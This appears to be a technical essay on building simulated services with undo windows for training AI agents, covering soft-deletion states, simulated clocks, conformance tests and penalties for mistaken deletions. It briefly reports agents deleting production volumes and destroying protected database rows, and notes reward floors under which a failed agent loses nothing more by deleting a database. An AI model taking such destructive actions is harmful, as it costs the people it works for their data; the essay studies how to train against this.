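The designer of a simulated environment writes its rules, so they could give every action an accurate undo record. However, research on agents has focused less on recovery than on memory. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found more work on storing and retrieving this information than on repairing it or rolling it back. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

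Researchers often have an undo that the agent lacks. *MobileGym* (2026) describes a simulated Android-like phone that runs in a browser. Researchers can save its state, reset it, compare two states or start several runs from the same moment. For instance, they could let one run continue after a wrong deletion and start another from just before it. The agent sees only screenshots and uses the phone's ordinary controls, so it can't reset the phone's state. If a designer gave the agent the reset as an undo tool, the agent could learn that even sending a message can easily be undone.

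*Gecko* (2026) replaces real tools with a simulator. Its instructions require it to update the stored data after every call that creates, changes or deletes something, but not after a call that only reads. A deleted file therefore stays deleted for the rest of the run. To model a trash folder, the simulator would also have to record where the file went and the deadline for restoring it.

Cancelling a flight on τ²-bench works much as it does in reality. According to Kang and colleagues, an agent that cancels a booking by mistake can only make a new one, with a new number, because it has no tool for reopening the old one. A language model plays the customer, who can object to a mistake or ask for something else.

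*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment whose clock keeps running while the model thinks. It imitates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, including ones for email, files, shopping and cabs. Designers can schedule events for a fixed time or for some time after another event. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. In another, a friend may reply with a new time for a meeting, and the agent must then update the calendar.

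Froger and colleagues say that in most earlier environments, including AppWorld and ToolSandbox, the data change only when the agent acts. In such environments, nothing can expire while the agent waits. They put τ²-bench in the same group, although its simulated customer can also act.

In the table, "open" marks a point that a designer should check in the environment's code. It does not mean that the feature is missing.

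| Environment | Trash state | Clock | Expiry of an undo | People who react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Open | Data change only when the agent acts | Open | Open |
| ToolSandbox | Open | Data change only when the agent acts | Open | Open |
| τ²-bench | None for cancelled flights; otherwise open | Data change only when the agent or the customer acts | Open | A simulated customer |
| Gaia2 | Open | Runs while the model thinks | Open | Contacts who can reply |
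| MobileGym | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Gecko | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Gaia2 is the best starting point for modelling undo windows, because it already has a clock and people who reply. But it records the agent's actions in no more detail than MCP's read-only hint. It labels each tool either "read-only" or "write", so moving a file to the trash and permanently deleting it would both count as writes.

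Gaia2's automatic grader could also penalise an agent for correcting itself. The grader compares the agent's writes with a reference list and requires the names and number of the calls to match. If an agent deleted the wrong contact and immediately added it back, the rule, taken literally, would fail the run because of the two extra writes, even if the contact list ended up correct. A failed check also ends the scenario, so the agent can't repair a mistake that a simulated colleague would have pointed out an hour later. A designer who wanted to reward recovery would have to change the grader as well as add a trash folder.

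## How can a simulated service reproduce an undo window?

A simulated service reproduces an undo window if the same restore call succeeds before the deadline and fails after it. The simulator therefore has to record when each deletion happened, which endpoint caused it and who may reverse it.

Simulators that replay recorded responses can't reproduce an undo window. *Firefly* (2026) describes one that matches each of the agent's calls to a store of real tool responses. The paper reports that 78.9% of the responses reaching the agent were exact copies of real ones, and that no response depended on the time of the call. This makes training repeatable, but if the store contained a successful restore from hour 47, the simulator would also return it at hour 49, even if the undo window closed at hour 48.

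A language model that plays the service can also lose track of changes. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) reports that an AI judge rated 96.0% of 26,716 responses from such a simulator as valid. When a call read data that an earlier call had changed, the judge rated only 88.7% of responses both valid and consistent with earlier events. If such errors were independent, ten of these reads in a row would all be right only about 30% of the time. It is safer to track the data with ordinary code and use a language model only to play the people who write to the agent.

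### States and transitions

A programmer can treat each file or volume as a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and changes state only when a listed event occurs. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) models cloud resources this way. API calls trigger the transitions, and a transition can have conditions. For example, a user can delete a network address only if nothing is using it.

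A simulated service needs up to four states to model deletion: active, soft-deleted, administrator-only and purged. An ordinary user can restore a soft-deleted object, but only an administrator can restore one in the administrator-only state.

A file in an organisation's Google Drive can pass through all four states, but some services skip one. In NetApp's storage software, a deleted volume goes straight to a recovery queue, and NetApp's *How to use the Volume Recovery Queue* directs users to an administration tool to get it back.

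| Current state | What triggers the change | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The owner calls the trash endpoint | Soft-deleted for 30 days |
| Active | The owner calls the delete endpoint | Purged, unless a test shows that an administrator can restore the file |
| Soft-deleted | The owner restores the file | Active |
| Soft-deleted | The owner empties the trash, or 30 days pass | Administrator-only for 25 days |
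| Administrator-only | An administrator restores the file | Active |
| Administrator-only | 25 days pass | Purged |

The pseudocode below covers all of these transitions except emptying the trash early, which would call `end_window` immediately. The windows and permissions come from a separate list of rules, so a designer can change them without rewriting the program.

```
delete(object, endpoint, caller):
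    if caller may not use endpoint on object: return "permission denied"
    object.rule = the rule for endpoint on the simulated date
    if object.rule.user_window == 0:
        purge(object)
    else:
        object.state = "soft-deleted"
        object.timer = clock.schedule(object.rule.user_window, end_window, object)
    return "deleted"
```

restore(object, caller):
    if object.state == "active": return "nothing to restore"
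    if object.state == "purged": return "not found"
    if caller may not restore from object.state: return "permission denied"
    clock.cancel(object.timer)
    object.state = "active"
    return "restored"

end_window(object):
    if object.state == "soft-deleted" and object.rule.admin_window > 0:
        object.state = "administrator-only"
        object.timer = clock.schedule(object.rule.admin_window, end_window, object)
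    else:
        purge(object)

purge(object):
    erase the object's data
    object.state = "purged"
```

Restoring an object must cancel its purge timer. Suppose an agent deletes a volume at hour 0, restores it at hour 10 and deletes it again at hour 20. With a 48-hour window, the purge should come at hour 68. If the first timer is still running, the simulator will destroy the volume at hour 48, which is 20 hours early.

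The simplified Railway code that Abdelwahab published contains two transitions that this design leaves out. If the deletion process fails, the code clears the deletion date, so the volume counts as active again. The code also stops checking for cancellations after the 48 hours, although the purge may then take up to an hour. During that time the data may still exist, but nobody can save them. Few training tasks depend on these transitions, but a simulator that models outages should include both.

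### A clock that can jump ahead

Nobody wants to wait two days for each test, so the simulator needs a simulated clock. The payment company Stripe built one to let businesses test subscriptions. When a tester asks the clock to move to a later time, it repeats the following steps, according to Stripe's *Test clocks*:

1. Find the next event for any object that uses the clock.
2. If that event comes after the requested time, set the clock to the requested time and stop.
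3. Otherwise, carry out the event, set the clock to its time and return to step 1.

The clock has to search for due events again after each one, because one event can schedule another. In Stripe's example, a tester moves the clock from 19:00 to 06:30 the next morning, and an event at midnight schedules another for 01:30. Similarly, in the deletion design, the administrator's window starts when the user's window ends.

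Every part of the simulator must take the time from this clock. Stripe changed its billing software to get the time from a "time provider", which returns either the real or the simulated time. Stripe also excluded test objects from its ordinary scheduler, which would otherwise have processed them in real time.

The designer also has to decide when the clock moves during an episode (one attempt at a task). The simulator can add a few seconds for each tool call and jump ahead when the agent waits or when the user goes home in the task's scenario. The day of the week can also matter, because if an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back in the office.

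If a restore call arrives at exactly hour 48 and the simulator runs all due events first, the call fails. A real service might purge the volume a few minutes late, so a grader should not depend on the outcome of a call so close to the deadline.

### One volume, two endpoints

Suppose an agent deletes a volume at hour 0 and someone tries to restore it at hour 47 or hour 49. The two attempts need separate runs from the same starting state, because a successful restore at hour 47 would leave nothing to restore at hour 49. The last column shows an endpoint that deletes immediately.

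| Hour | 48-hour window, restore at hour 47 | 48-hour window, restore at hour 49 | Immediate deletion, restores at both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Soft-deleted | Soft-deleted | Purged |
| 47 | Restore succeeds, timer cancelled | Soft-deleted | Restore fails |
| 48 | Active | The clock purges the volume | Purged |
| 49 | Active | Restore fails | Restore fails |

Some endpoints delete storage volumes permanently, while others allow time to undo the deletion. The cloud company Akamai warns in *Delete a volume* that deletion through its endpoint can't be undone. Railway's endpoint deleted immediately when the PocketOS agent used it on 24 April 2026, but had a 48-hour undo window by 1 May. A simulated episode set in April therefore needs a different rule from one set in June, even though the agent makes the same call.

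Operations with similar effects may also need separate undo rules. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked Railway for help after replacing a production database's volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour window applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if they had wiped it.

Backups need separate timers. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for a month and monthly backups for three months. But wiping a Railway volume also deletes its backups, so the simulated wipe endpoint must delete them immediately.

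### What users see during the window

A simulator with only two states, "exists" and "deleted", would leave out the situations that confuse people most. Customers on Railway's support forum describe several.

In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (August 2026), meirelon reported that Railway's API and command-line program had both confirmed a volume's deletion, but the volume was still listed as "READY", like a healthy one. meirelon tried five ways of deleting it, including attaching it to a new service and then deleting the service. Railway's support bot replied that the first deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, posted the same month, alfer-svg also mistook a pending deletion for a failed one.

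An agent could easily make this mistake too, because checking the result of a call is normally good practice. It might conclude that the deletion had failed and try something more drastic, such as deleting the whole project. A simulator built from Railway's published code would not reproduce the problem. That code looks only for volumes without a deletion date and reports an error if it finds none, so it would reject the second deletion, whereas meirelon kept getting confirmations.

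In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another customer accidentally deleted a development database's volume and tried to recover it by reattaching it to a service. The command reported success, and the volume list showed it as attached and "Ready", with a scheduled deletion date. But the customer couldn't read any files on it and eventually lost the data. According to the support bot, Railway freezes soft-deleted volumes, and the customer should have used the restoration link that Railway had emailed to the administrators.

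An agent may have no access to the restore link emailed to administrators. Railway's command-line documentation lists commands to delete, attach and browse volumes, but none to restore them. An agent limited to the command line can delete a volume, which starts the 48-hour window, but can't restore it. The undo record should therefore list the administrators' mailbox as the way to restore the volume.

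A third account contradicts the explanation that deleted volumes are frozen. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 wrote that a reattached volume was serving a live website, even though Railway still planned to delete it on 12 August. The bot confirmed the date and didn't mention a freeze. If the customer was right, the website was about to lose its database, and nobody would have known from visiting it. The simulator should store "in use" and "deletion scheduled" as separate facts, because both can apply at once.

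Soft-deleted data can also block the next task. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan couldn't reinstall a program because its old volume still counted towards the resource limit, and customers couldn't purge volumes early. Another customer, ddsna, reached a limit of ten volumes because deleted ones still counted. If a simulator frees the space immediately, an agent would learn to delete an old volume to make room for a new one, but on Railway the space isn't available until two days after the deletion.

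### People who act before the undo

So far, only the agent and the clock change the data. In real use, other people may read a wrong price, forward it, spend money they received by mistake or edit a file that somebody later restores. When the agent acts, the simulator can draw a delay for each person from a probability distribution and schedule their action as an event on the clock.

Suppose an agent enters wrong prices in a shared price list at 9:00 and restores the saved copy at 12:00. The same restore call can have any of four results, depending on the delays.

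| What happens before 12:00 | Result of the restore |
|---|---|
| Nobody opens the file | The right prices are back, and nothing else has changed |
| A customer reads a price at 10:00 | The right prices are back, but the customer expects the wrong one |
| A colleague corrects a phone number at 11:00 | The right prices are back, but the correction is gone |
| An administrator deletes old versions at 11:30 to save space | The restore fails |

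The simulator should schedule "the customer opens the price list", not "the customer reads the wrong price". If the agent corrects the list at 9:30, a customer who opens it at 10:00 will see the right price. Forwarding works the same way, except that it creates a separate copy that the agent can't change.

For a payment, the simulator can randomly choose when the recipient withdraws money and how much. The same reversal may then recover the full payment on the first evening but not the next day.

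Notice time should depend on these events too, because the person who reads a wrong price is often the one who reports it. A file that nobody opens does little harm but may stay wrong for months. If the designer draws reading times and notice times independently, in some runs a colleague will report an error in a file that nobody has opened.

#### Which delays have data behind them

The designer can copy deadlines from a service's rules, but has much less evidence about how quickly people act.

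| Quantity | Available evidence | How far it can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an undo window | The service's documentation or rulebook | Well, if it is current |
| Time to restore a large storage bucket | Google's rate of about 10 million objects an hour | As a starting value |
| Success of recalling an email within an organisation | Microsoft's figure of over 90% | Roughly, because it comes from Microsoft's own employees |
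| Share of a wrong payment that banks can freeze | The FBI's 58% | For large frauds reported quickly, but not for ordinary mistakes |
| Time until someone reads, forwards or edits | A company's own activity logs | An assumption without such logs |
| Time until a recipient spends the money | None of the payment rules give one | An assumption |
| Notice time | A company's incident records | An assumption without such records |

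Assumptions can change the results a great deal. A simple model is that the chance of a customer having read the price list after t hours is

P = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time by which half of all customers have read it. If h is two hours, 65% of customers have read the wrong price by the time the agent restores the file at 12:00. If h is eight hours, only 23% have. A designer who has no logs should run the environment with several values of h and check whether the same agents still do best.

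The designer can compare two agents fairly by reusing random numbers, so that both face a customer who opens the file at 10:00. Otherwise, one agent may look better only because its simulated customers opened the file later.

### Testing the simulator against the real service

A conformance test sends the same calls to the real service and the simulator and compares what happens. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack this way. They recorded 169 requests and responses from real accounts, wrote 328 automated tests and noted 65 surprising behaviors of the real services.

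Li and colleagues found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug in their simulated services. In one kind, a call changed the data differently than it would in the real service. In another, the simulator stored a fixed value where the real service calculates one. A field that shows whether a user can still restore a file could easily have the second bug, because its value must change when the undo window closes.

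Their automated tests mainly compare the structure of responses, such as which fields they contain, so a simulated trash folder whose items never expired could pass. *MIRAGE* (2026) adds a stricter test, which requires the simulator to return the right sequence of status codes, the right structure, and values that match the real service's wherever the calling program reads them. For an undo window, those values include the deadline and whether the restore worked.

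Testing a 48-hour window takes a disposable account, four volumes that each contain a known file, and a little over two days. The tester deletes all four volumes at hour 0 and restores them with the links Railway emails.

| Volume | What the tester does next | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Restores it at hour 47 | Is the volume still recoverable? |
| B | Restores it at hour 49 | Has the window closed? |
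| C | Deletes it again at hour 24, then restores it at hour 49 | Does a second deletion restart the clock? |
| D | Attaches it to a database at hour 1 and tries to read the file | Does Railway freeze deleted volumes? |

Testing volume D could resolve the contradiction between the customers' reports. After each step, the tester should also list the volumes and record exactly what Railway returns, because the simulator must also reproduce the misleading "READY". The tester can make the same calls on the simulator in seconds by setting its clock forward.

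The simulator and the real service must start from the same data. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reconstructed the state before each real call and loaded it into its simulator. Otherwise, a call could fail only because the simulator lacked a particular user. For undo tests, this state must include the time of each deletion and the endpoint used.

Tests often ignore timestamps because they differ on every run. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) ignores them when comparing two versions of a banking system, and acknowledges that it would miss a fault that affected only the timestamps. In a test of an undo window, such a fault could be a deadline set 24 hours too early. The tester should compare the time between deletion and deadline in the real and simulated services.

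Established simulators have errors of this kind too. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that a widely used imitation of Amazon's cloud lets users delete a virtual network that still has an internet gateway, which Amazon does not allow. The imitation also covers only about a third of the operations in the four services they examined. They then had a language model turn Amazon's documentation into state machines, and the resulting simulator matched the real cloud in 11 of 12 test sequences. A simulator that the same model coded directly matched in only 3. Twelve sequences is a small sample, but some of the second simulator's errors were of a kind that state machines are meant to prevent, such as reporting success when asked to start a virtual machine that was already running.

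#### Dating the rules

Every rule in the simulator should be labelled with the date of its source, the date of its last test and the type of account, because services can change their rules. Li and colleagues captured all their real responses between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of using them. A month later, Railway changed its rule for volumes.

Two customers of the same company can have different undo rules on the same day. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change that the data company released in a 2026 bundle of updates. If the bundle is on, the service takes snapshots of a storage volume before deleting it and removes them later; otherwise it takes none. The simulator's rule should therefore also record which settings the tested account had.

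A program can watch the documentation pages and rerun the tests when the text changes. It should also run them on a schedule, because a service can change before its documentation does.

#### Windows too long to test

A tester can wait for a Railway volume's two-day undo window to end, but waiting for SharePoint's 93-day window is much less practical. Where customers can choose the window, the tester can set the shortest one. Microsoft Azure allows a one-day window, so the tester can check what happens when it expires the next day and rely on the documentation for longer settings.

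Some services let customers move a test clock. Stripe allows this only in test accounts and only forward, by at most two billing periods at a time. A tester can therefore check a yearly renewal in minutes. The clock covers Stripe's billing objects, such as subscriptions and invoices, so testers can't use it to see what happens to a deleted file on another service.

Without a shorter setting or a test clock, the simulator has to use the documented value, and the rule should be marked as untested. Some documented values are only minimums. For example, NetApp keeps a deleted volume for "at least 12 hours" by default. The simulator could draw the purge time from a range that starts at hour 12, so an agent could sometimes recover a volume at hour 15 but couldn't rely on it.

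### Searching for a way back

Once the simulator works, a program can search it for ways to undo an action, including ways the simulator's designer didn't think of. Research on automated planning calls this undoability checking. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba et al., 2016) describes a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action is possible only when certain facts are true, and taking it adds some facts and removes others.

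An action is undoable in a particular state if later actions can restore that state exactly, and undoable in general if this holds in every reachable state where the action is possible. The undo can take several steps. In one of the planning problems, flying a plane to another city uses fuel, so undoing the flight means refueling, flying back and refueling again.

Checking every state separately soon becomes impossible because each additional fact can double the number of states. Daum and colleagues instead give a planner a single problem with an unknown starting state. The planner may check facts along the way and use them to choose its next step. For example, after an instrument on a satellite is switched off, switching it on again removes its calibration. The satellite must therefore also turn towards a calibration target, and the turn it needs depends on where it is pointing.

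Daum and colleagues also test a weaker property, which they call rectifiability. It only requires the undo to reach a state where every earlier fact is true again, even if other facts are true too. This assumes the extra facts do no harm, which is reasonable for a leftover empty folder but not for a second charge on a customer's card.

They applied the method to a model of 35 operations in Amazon's cloud. The check took about 15 seconds and classified every operation correctly. Only one operation, which creates a group of machines that grows and shrinks with demand, could not be undone, but it was rectifiable. An earlier checker wrongly rejected operations such as starting a machine unless someone first added missing conditions by hand. The new checker worked out those conditions itself.

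An undo window is a case of partial undoability, because the undo works in some states but not others. Daum and colleagues found partial undoability much harder to compute. They had to limit the search severely, and then found partial undo plans in only five of the planning problems.

In a simulator, the designer can avoid most of this difficulty by searching from saved states. The program loads the volume's state at hour 47 and tries every sequence of calls up to a certain length, then does the same for hour 49. With 20 possible calls, there are 8,420 sequences of up to three calls. The number grows quickly when calls can take many inputs, so the program should try only inputs that refer to the affected objects.

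The designer can use the results to fill in the undo record with whether a route exists at that moment, the fewest calls it takes and which permissions it needs. The search can also expose mistakes in the simulator, such as a forgotten endpoint that brings back purged data. The designer has to decide whether states that differ only in their identifiers count as the same. A new volume with the same files may have a new identifier, and a program that looks for the old identifier will not find the volume.

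Daum and colleagues' model contains only facts and the agent's own actions. No time passes and nobody else acts, so it can't determine whether a colleague will edit the file before the undo. If the designer includes "the customer has read the price" as a fact that no action removes, the search will correctly find no complete undo. But it doesn't estimate the probability that an undo will succeed, or show whether anyone will notice the mistake in time or find the right way to reverse it. It would have classified the deletion of the development database as reversible, but the customer, who attached the volume instead of using the emailed link, still lost the data.

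### Changing the windows between episodes

If every volume in training has a 48-hour window, an agent can do well by memorising the number. It may then assume it has 48 hours on a service that deletes immediately. To discourage this, the designer can draw a different window for each episode, from a range based on real services. Volumes have no window at Akamai, 12 hours at NetApp and 48 hours at Railway, while storage buckets can have windows of weeks or months.

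The agent must be able to find out how long the undo window is before it acts, or varying the length only adds noise. The designer can put this information in a settings page, in the service's documentation or in the response to a preview call. Looking it up should take a little time, and some episodes should have a window of zero, so that an agent that doesn't check sometimes destroys data permanently.

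Simulated services should also vary their responses to the deletion. After learning why the volume was still listed, meirelon suggested that Railway state in its confirmation that it keeps the data for 48 hours. Some simulated services can include such a notice, while others return only "true", as Railway's API did. An agent trained only on helpful messages would be poorly prepared for a bare "true".

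A simulated service should have a fictional name if its undo window is invented. If the simulator gives "Google Drive" a 3-day trash period, the agent may learn something false about the real product. When the designer uses a real name, the undo rule should match the real service's rule on the episode's date.

To find out whether agents have learned to check the undo window, the designer can test them with window lengths that were not used in training, such as 5 hours and 11 days, and check the log to see whether the agent read the window before deleting anything. The designer should also include windows that are still open when the episode ends. The grader will need a separate rule for these.

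## How large should the penalty for a mistaken action be?

Developers often set penalties by hand. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which trains agents on Atlassian's workplace software, subtracts 0.25 from the reward in one kind of task if the agent fails to create a required item, and 0.30 in another. Such numbers can work, but they aren't tied to the damage a mistake does or the chance of undoing it. A designer can instead set the penalty to the average loss from a mistake, using the undo record and an estimate of the harm.

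### An expected loss

The following formula is an illustration, and all the values in the examples are assumptions:

L = (1 − s)H + s(c + r), where s = F(T) × q

- **H** is the harm if nobody ever undoes the mistake.
- **F(T)** is the chance that someone who can reverse the mistake notices it within the undo window T.
- **q** is the chance that recovery then works.
- **c** is the cost of the recovery and **r** is the residue, both in the same units as H.

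The chance of a successful undo is therefore s. If the undo succeeds, the loss is c + r, and otherwise it is H.

Suppose H is 100, c + r is 5, q is 0.99, and the notice time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two days. An unnoticed mistake then has the same chance of being noticed in the next hour, however old it is, and F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/2), with T in days. For a 48-hour window, F(T) is 0.632 and s is 0.626, so the loss is 0.374 × 100 + 0.626 × 5, or about 40.5.

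| Undo rule | F(T) | s | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate permanent deletion | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 30-second delay | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Almost 100 |
| 48-hour window | 0.632 | 0.626 | 40.5 |
| 30-day trash | Almost 1 | 0.99 | 6.0 |

If the undo window is only as long as the average time it takes to notice a mistake, people still notice 37% of mistakes too late. With the 30-day trash, they notice nearly all of them in time, and the remaining loss comes from the work of recovery and the 1% of recovery attempts that fail. Extending that window to 93 days would hardly change the loss.

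These differences determine when an agent should check before acting. If 5% of an agent's deletions are mistaken, it loses an average of 5 points per deletion when deletion is permanent, 2 points with a 48-hour window, and 0.3 points with a 30-day trash. If checking prevents every error but carries a 1-point penalty for delay, it is worthwhile in the first two cases but not the third.

Even a large penalty has no effect once the reward has reached its minimum. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, for example, limits the final reward to between 0 and 1. Under that limit, an agent whose reward has already fallen to 0 for failing its task loses nothing more by deleting a database. A designer can avoid this by allowing negative rewards.

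### How long does it take to notice a mistake?

The 30-second delay above barely reduces the loss because people rarely notice a mistake that quickly, but an agent might. If the agent rereads its work at once and catches half of its errors within the 30 seconds, F(T) rises to about 0.5 and the loss falls to about 53. With a 48-hour window, the same immediate check cuts the loss from 40.5 to about 23. Rereading afterward doesn't reduce the loss from an immediate permanent deletion, so the agent has to check before deleting.

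An agent that checks its work could plausibly catch half of its mistakes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through typed commands. They replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution and graded it, so they knew whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it. On average, the agents' checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where coding agents add features to a program in stages, the agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. An agent that caught only 5.1% of its mistakes would reduce the loss under a 30-second delay only to 95. Agents probably catch fewer errors in this setting because an agent starting on a new feature has little reason to recheck the last one.

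A single exponential curve doesn't fit agents' error correction well. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help. When an agent visibly recognised an error, it usually did so about one step after making it. The median correction took two or three steps, depending on the type of task, but the slowest took 78. The other 678 errors were still there when the run ended.

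A better model lets the agent catch a share a of its mistakes at once, and assumes that nobody ever notices a share n. If people notice the rest after m days on average, then for any window long enough for the agent's own check,

F(T) = a + (1 − a − n)(1 − e^(−T/m))

The share of mistakes that nobody notices, n, matters most for long windows. If n is 10% and the agent catches nothing itself, the loss rises from 40.5 to 46.5 for a 48-hour window and from 6.0 to 15.4 for a 30-day trash. H may need to be lower for files that nobody misses.

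Notice time also depends on monitoring. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that the time to revert edits on Wikipedia almost doubled when a program that reverts vandalism was out of service. If the mean notice time in the example doubles to four days, the loss for a 48-hour window rises to 63. A company that switches off its monitoring therefore increases the loss from each mistake, even though the service's undo rules stay the same.

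A company without incident records can use *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020) as a distant comparison. The study asked people when they had deleted their own social media posts. They reported making 24% of their deletions within two minutes of posting and 35% after more than a week. Many of the late deletions were probably of outdated posts rather than mistakes, but the answers are still a reason to test distributions with one peak in the first minutes and another much later.

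#### Noticing in time to act

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, separates errors that users failed to notice from errors they noticed too late to prevent the consequence. The formula can account for the second kind if T is the undo window minus the time a person needs to act. If it takes 12 hours to reach an administrator, a 48-hour window leaves 36 hours to notice the error, and the loss rises from 40.5 to about 50.

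In failed agent runs, the first sign of trouble often comes too late. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked three moments in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which they saw no correct recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. The point of no return came a median of one step after the error, while the first sign typically appeared about ten steps after it. Because all these runs failed, they overstate how often agents in general notice trouble too late.

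A recovery test can miss this problem if it starts the undo immediately. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) had small AI models work on a simulated shop's data in nine database systems. On ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, the agents destroyed or altered protected rows in 15.7% of runs with the standard settings. After the database's own undo, a loss remained in 3.9%. The researchers ran the undo within seconds of the mistake, which amounts to setting F(T) to 1, but by default ClickHouse can restore a dropped table for only 480 seconds. If mistakes took two days on average to notice, F(T) would be about 0.3%, and nearly all dropped tables would stay lost.

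### Does recovery work once somebody has noticed?

A value of 0.99 for q suits a restore button that someone has tested, but it is far too high if the agent has to rebuild what it broke. In Luo and colleagues' study, the agents reached a correct solution for only 49% of the errors they detected. An agent that detects 61% of its mistakes and repairs 49% of those reduces the loss in the example only to about 71.

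The chance that an agent notices a mistake and the chance that it recovers from it therefore need separate estimates. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents in software tasks recovered from their first mistake in 76% of cases, whether or not they had noticed it. When agents operated a computer through its screen, they recovered in 18% of cases if they had noticed the mistake and 16% if they had not. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents whose tools malfunction, also found only a modest link between noticing a fault and recovering from it.

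Combining different tasks in one estimate can reverse the apparent effect of noticing a mistake on recovery. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, agents noticed more of their mistakes in the screen-based tasks, where recovery was rare, so when the study pooled the two kinds of task, noticing seemed to make recovery less likely. A designer should therefore estimate q separately for each service and route.

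The value of q can also differ between two files in the same folder. Monash University backs up certain directories every night and deletes each backup some time after seven days. If someone creates a file and deletes it before the next nightly backup, nobody can recover it. So q is 0 for a report that an agent wrote and deleted the same afternoon, even though less than seven days have passed.

For messages and payments, recall and recovery rates can serve as rough starting values for q, within the limits already described. A measured recovery rate may already account for victims who noticed too late, as the FBI's rate for frozen payments does. Multiplying such a rate by F(T) would count late notice twice.

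### Harm that grows until the data are back

So far, a successful undo has cost 5 points no matter how long it took. But if an agent deletes a booking system's database, the company loses customers every hour until somebody restores it. A term for the harm in the meantime changes the formula to

L = (1 − s)H + s(c + r + D)

where D is the average harm between the mistake and the restoration, counting only the mistakes that somebody undoes. The value of r must then exclude lost time, or the penalty would include it twice.

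In the next example, harm grows by 10 points a day up to a maximum of 100. A 48-hour window with instant restoration now has an expected loss of 45.8. The table compares it with a 30-day window with slower restoration.

| Time to restore with the 30-day window | Expected loss | Compared with 45.8 for the 48-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | Better |
| 1 day | 35.4 | Better |
| 2 days | 45.2 | About the same |
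| 3 days | 54.9 | Worse |
| 5 days | 73.6 | Worse |

The longer window is worse once restoration takes more than about two days. If harm builds up twice as fast and reaches 100 after five days, the limit falls to about 12 hours. For an archive that nobody needs this month, D is close to zero, and the longer window is better even if restoration is slow.

Delays of this length occur in practice. *Restore Requests*, a help page from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), gives 24 hours as the normal time to restore current data and two working days for data more than two months old. Even urgent requests may take hours. If someone requests old data on a Friday evening, two working days can mean four calendar days, which would raise the loss in the example to about 64.

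### When the episode ends before the window closes

A training episode may last a few minutes, while the undo window lasts days. The horizon problem is that when the episode ends, a wrongly deleted file may still be in the trash, and nobody knows yet whether its owner will notice in time. A grader that counts the file as lost gives a penalty of 100, which is too high, but giving no penalty because somebody could still restore the file ignores the risk that nobody will.

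Some mistakes also stay hidden during the episode. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes errors by computer-using agents that first become visible more than 20 steps after their cause. If the episode ends after ten steps, neither the agent nor a simulated colleague has a chance to notice them.

One solution is to run the simulated clock forward after the agent has finished. Simulated people open their files, notice or miss the mistake and try to restore the data, and the grader bases the penalty on what happens. With the 48-hour window and the first set of values, the penalty is 100 in about 37% of runs and 5 in the rest, so an agent that makes the same mistake twice may get very different scores. The average penalty is 40.5, but the standard deviation is 46, so the average of 100 runs will typically be off by about 4.6.

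The other solution is to stop the clock and use the expected loss as the penalty, so that every such mistake receives a penalty of 40.5. This is faster and removes the luck, but it relies entirely on the formula, which doesn't account for a colleague who edits the restored file or an administrator who is on holiday. A reasonable compromise is to use the expected loss in routine training and run the clock forward on a sample of episodes. If the two average penalties differ, the designer should look for what the formula omits.

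A grader that does both in the same episode counts the harm twice. The table shows the average charge for one mistaken deletion.

| What the grader charges | 48-hour window | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The expected loss | 40.5 | 100 |
| The outcome after running the clock forward | 40.5 | 100 |
| Both | 81.1 | 200 |
| The expected loss, plus H for data that are already gone when the episode ends | 40.5 | 200 |

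Counting both doubles the penalty for deletion relative to everything else in the reward. The error in the last row is easier to overlook because only permanent deletion is counted twice. This makes permanent deletion look about five times as bad as the 48-hour window, when the correct ratio is about 2.5.

To count each harm once, the grader can penalize the harm that has already happened and add the expected loss only for outcomes that are still undecided. If an episode ends 24 hours after the deletion and somebody has already restored the volume, the penalty is 5 points. If nobody has noticed the deletion by then, only 24 hours of the window remain and the penalty is 63. The average over all runs is still 40.5. A grader that deducts 40.5 points at the moment of deletion must likewise return them when the agent restores the volume, and then deduct 5, so that deleting and restoring never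 scores higher than leaving the volume alone.

### Several mistakes in one task

If an agent makes several mistakes, their losses can be combined by taking the largest loss, multiplying probabilities or adding the losses together. The right method depends on how the mistakes are related.

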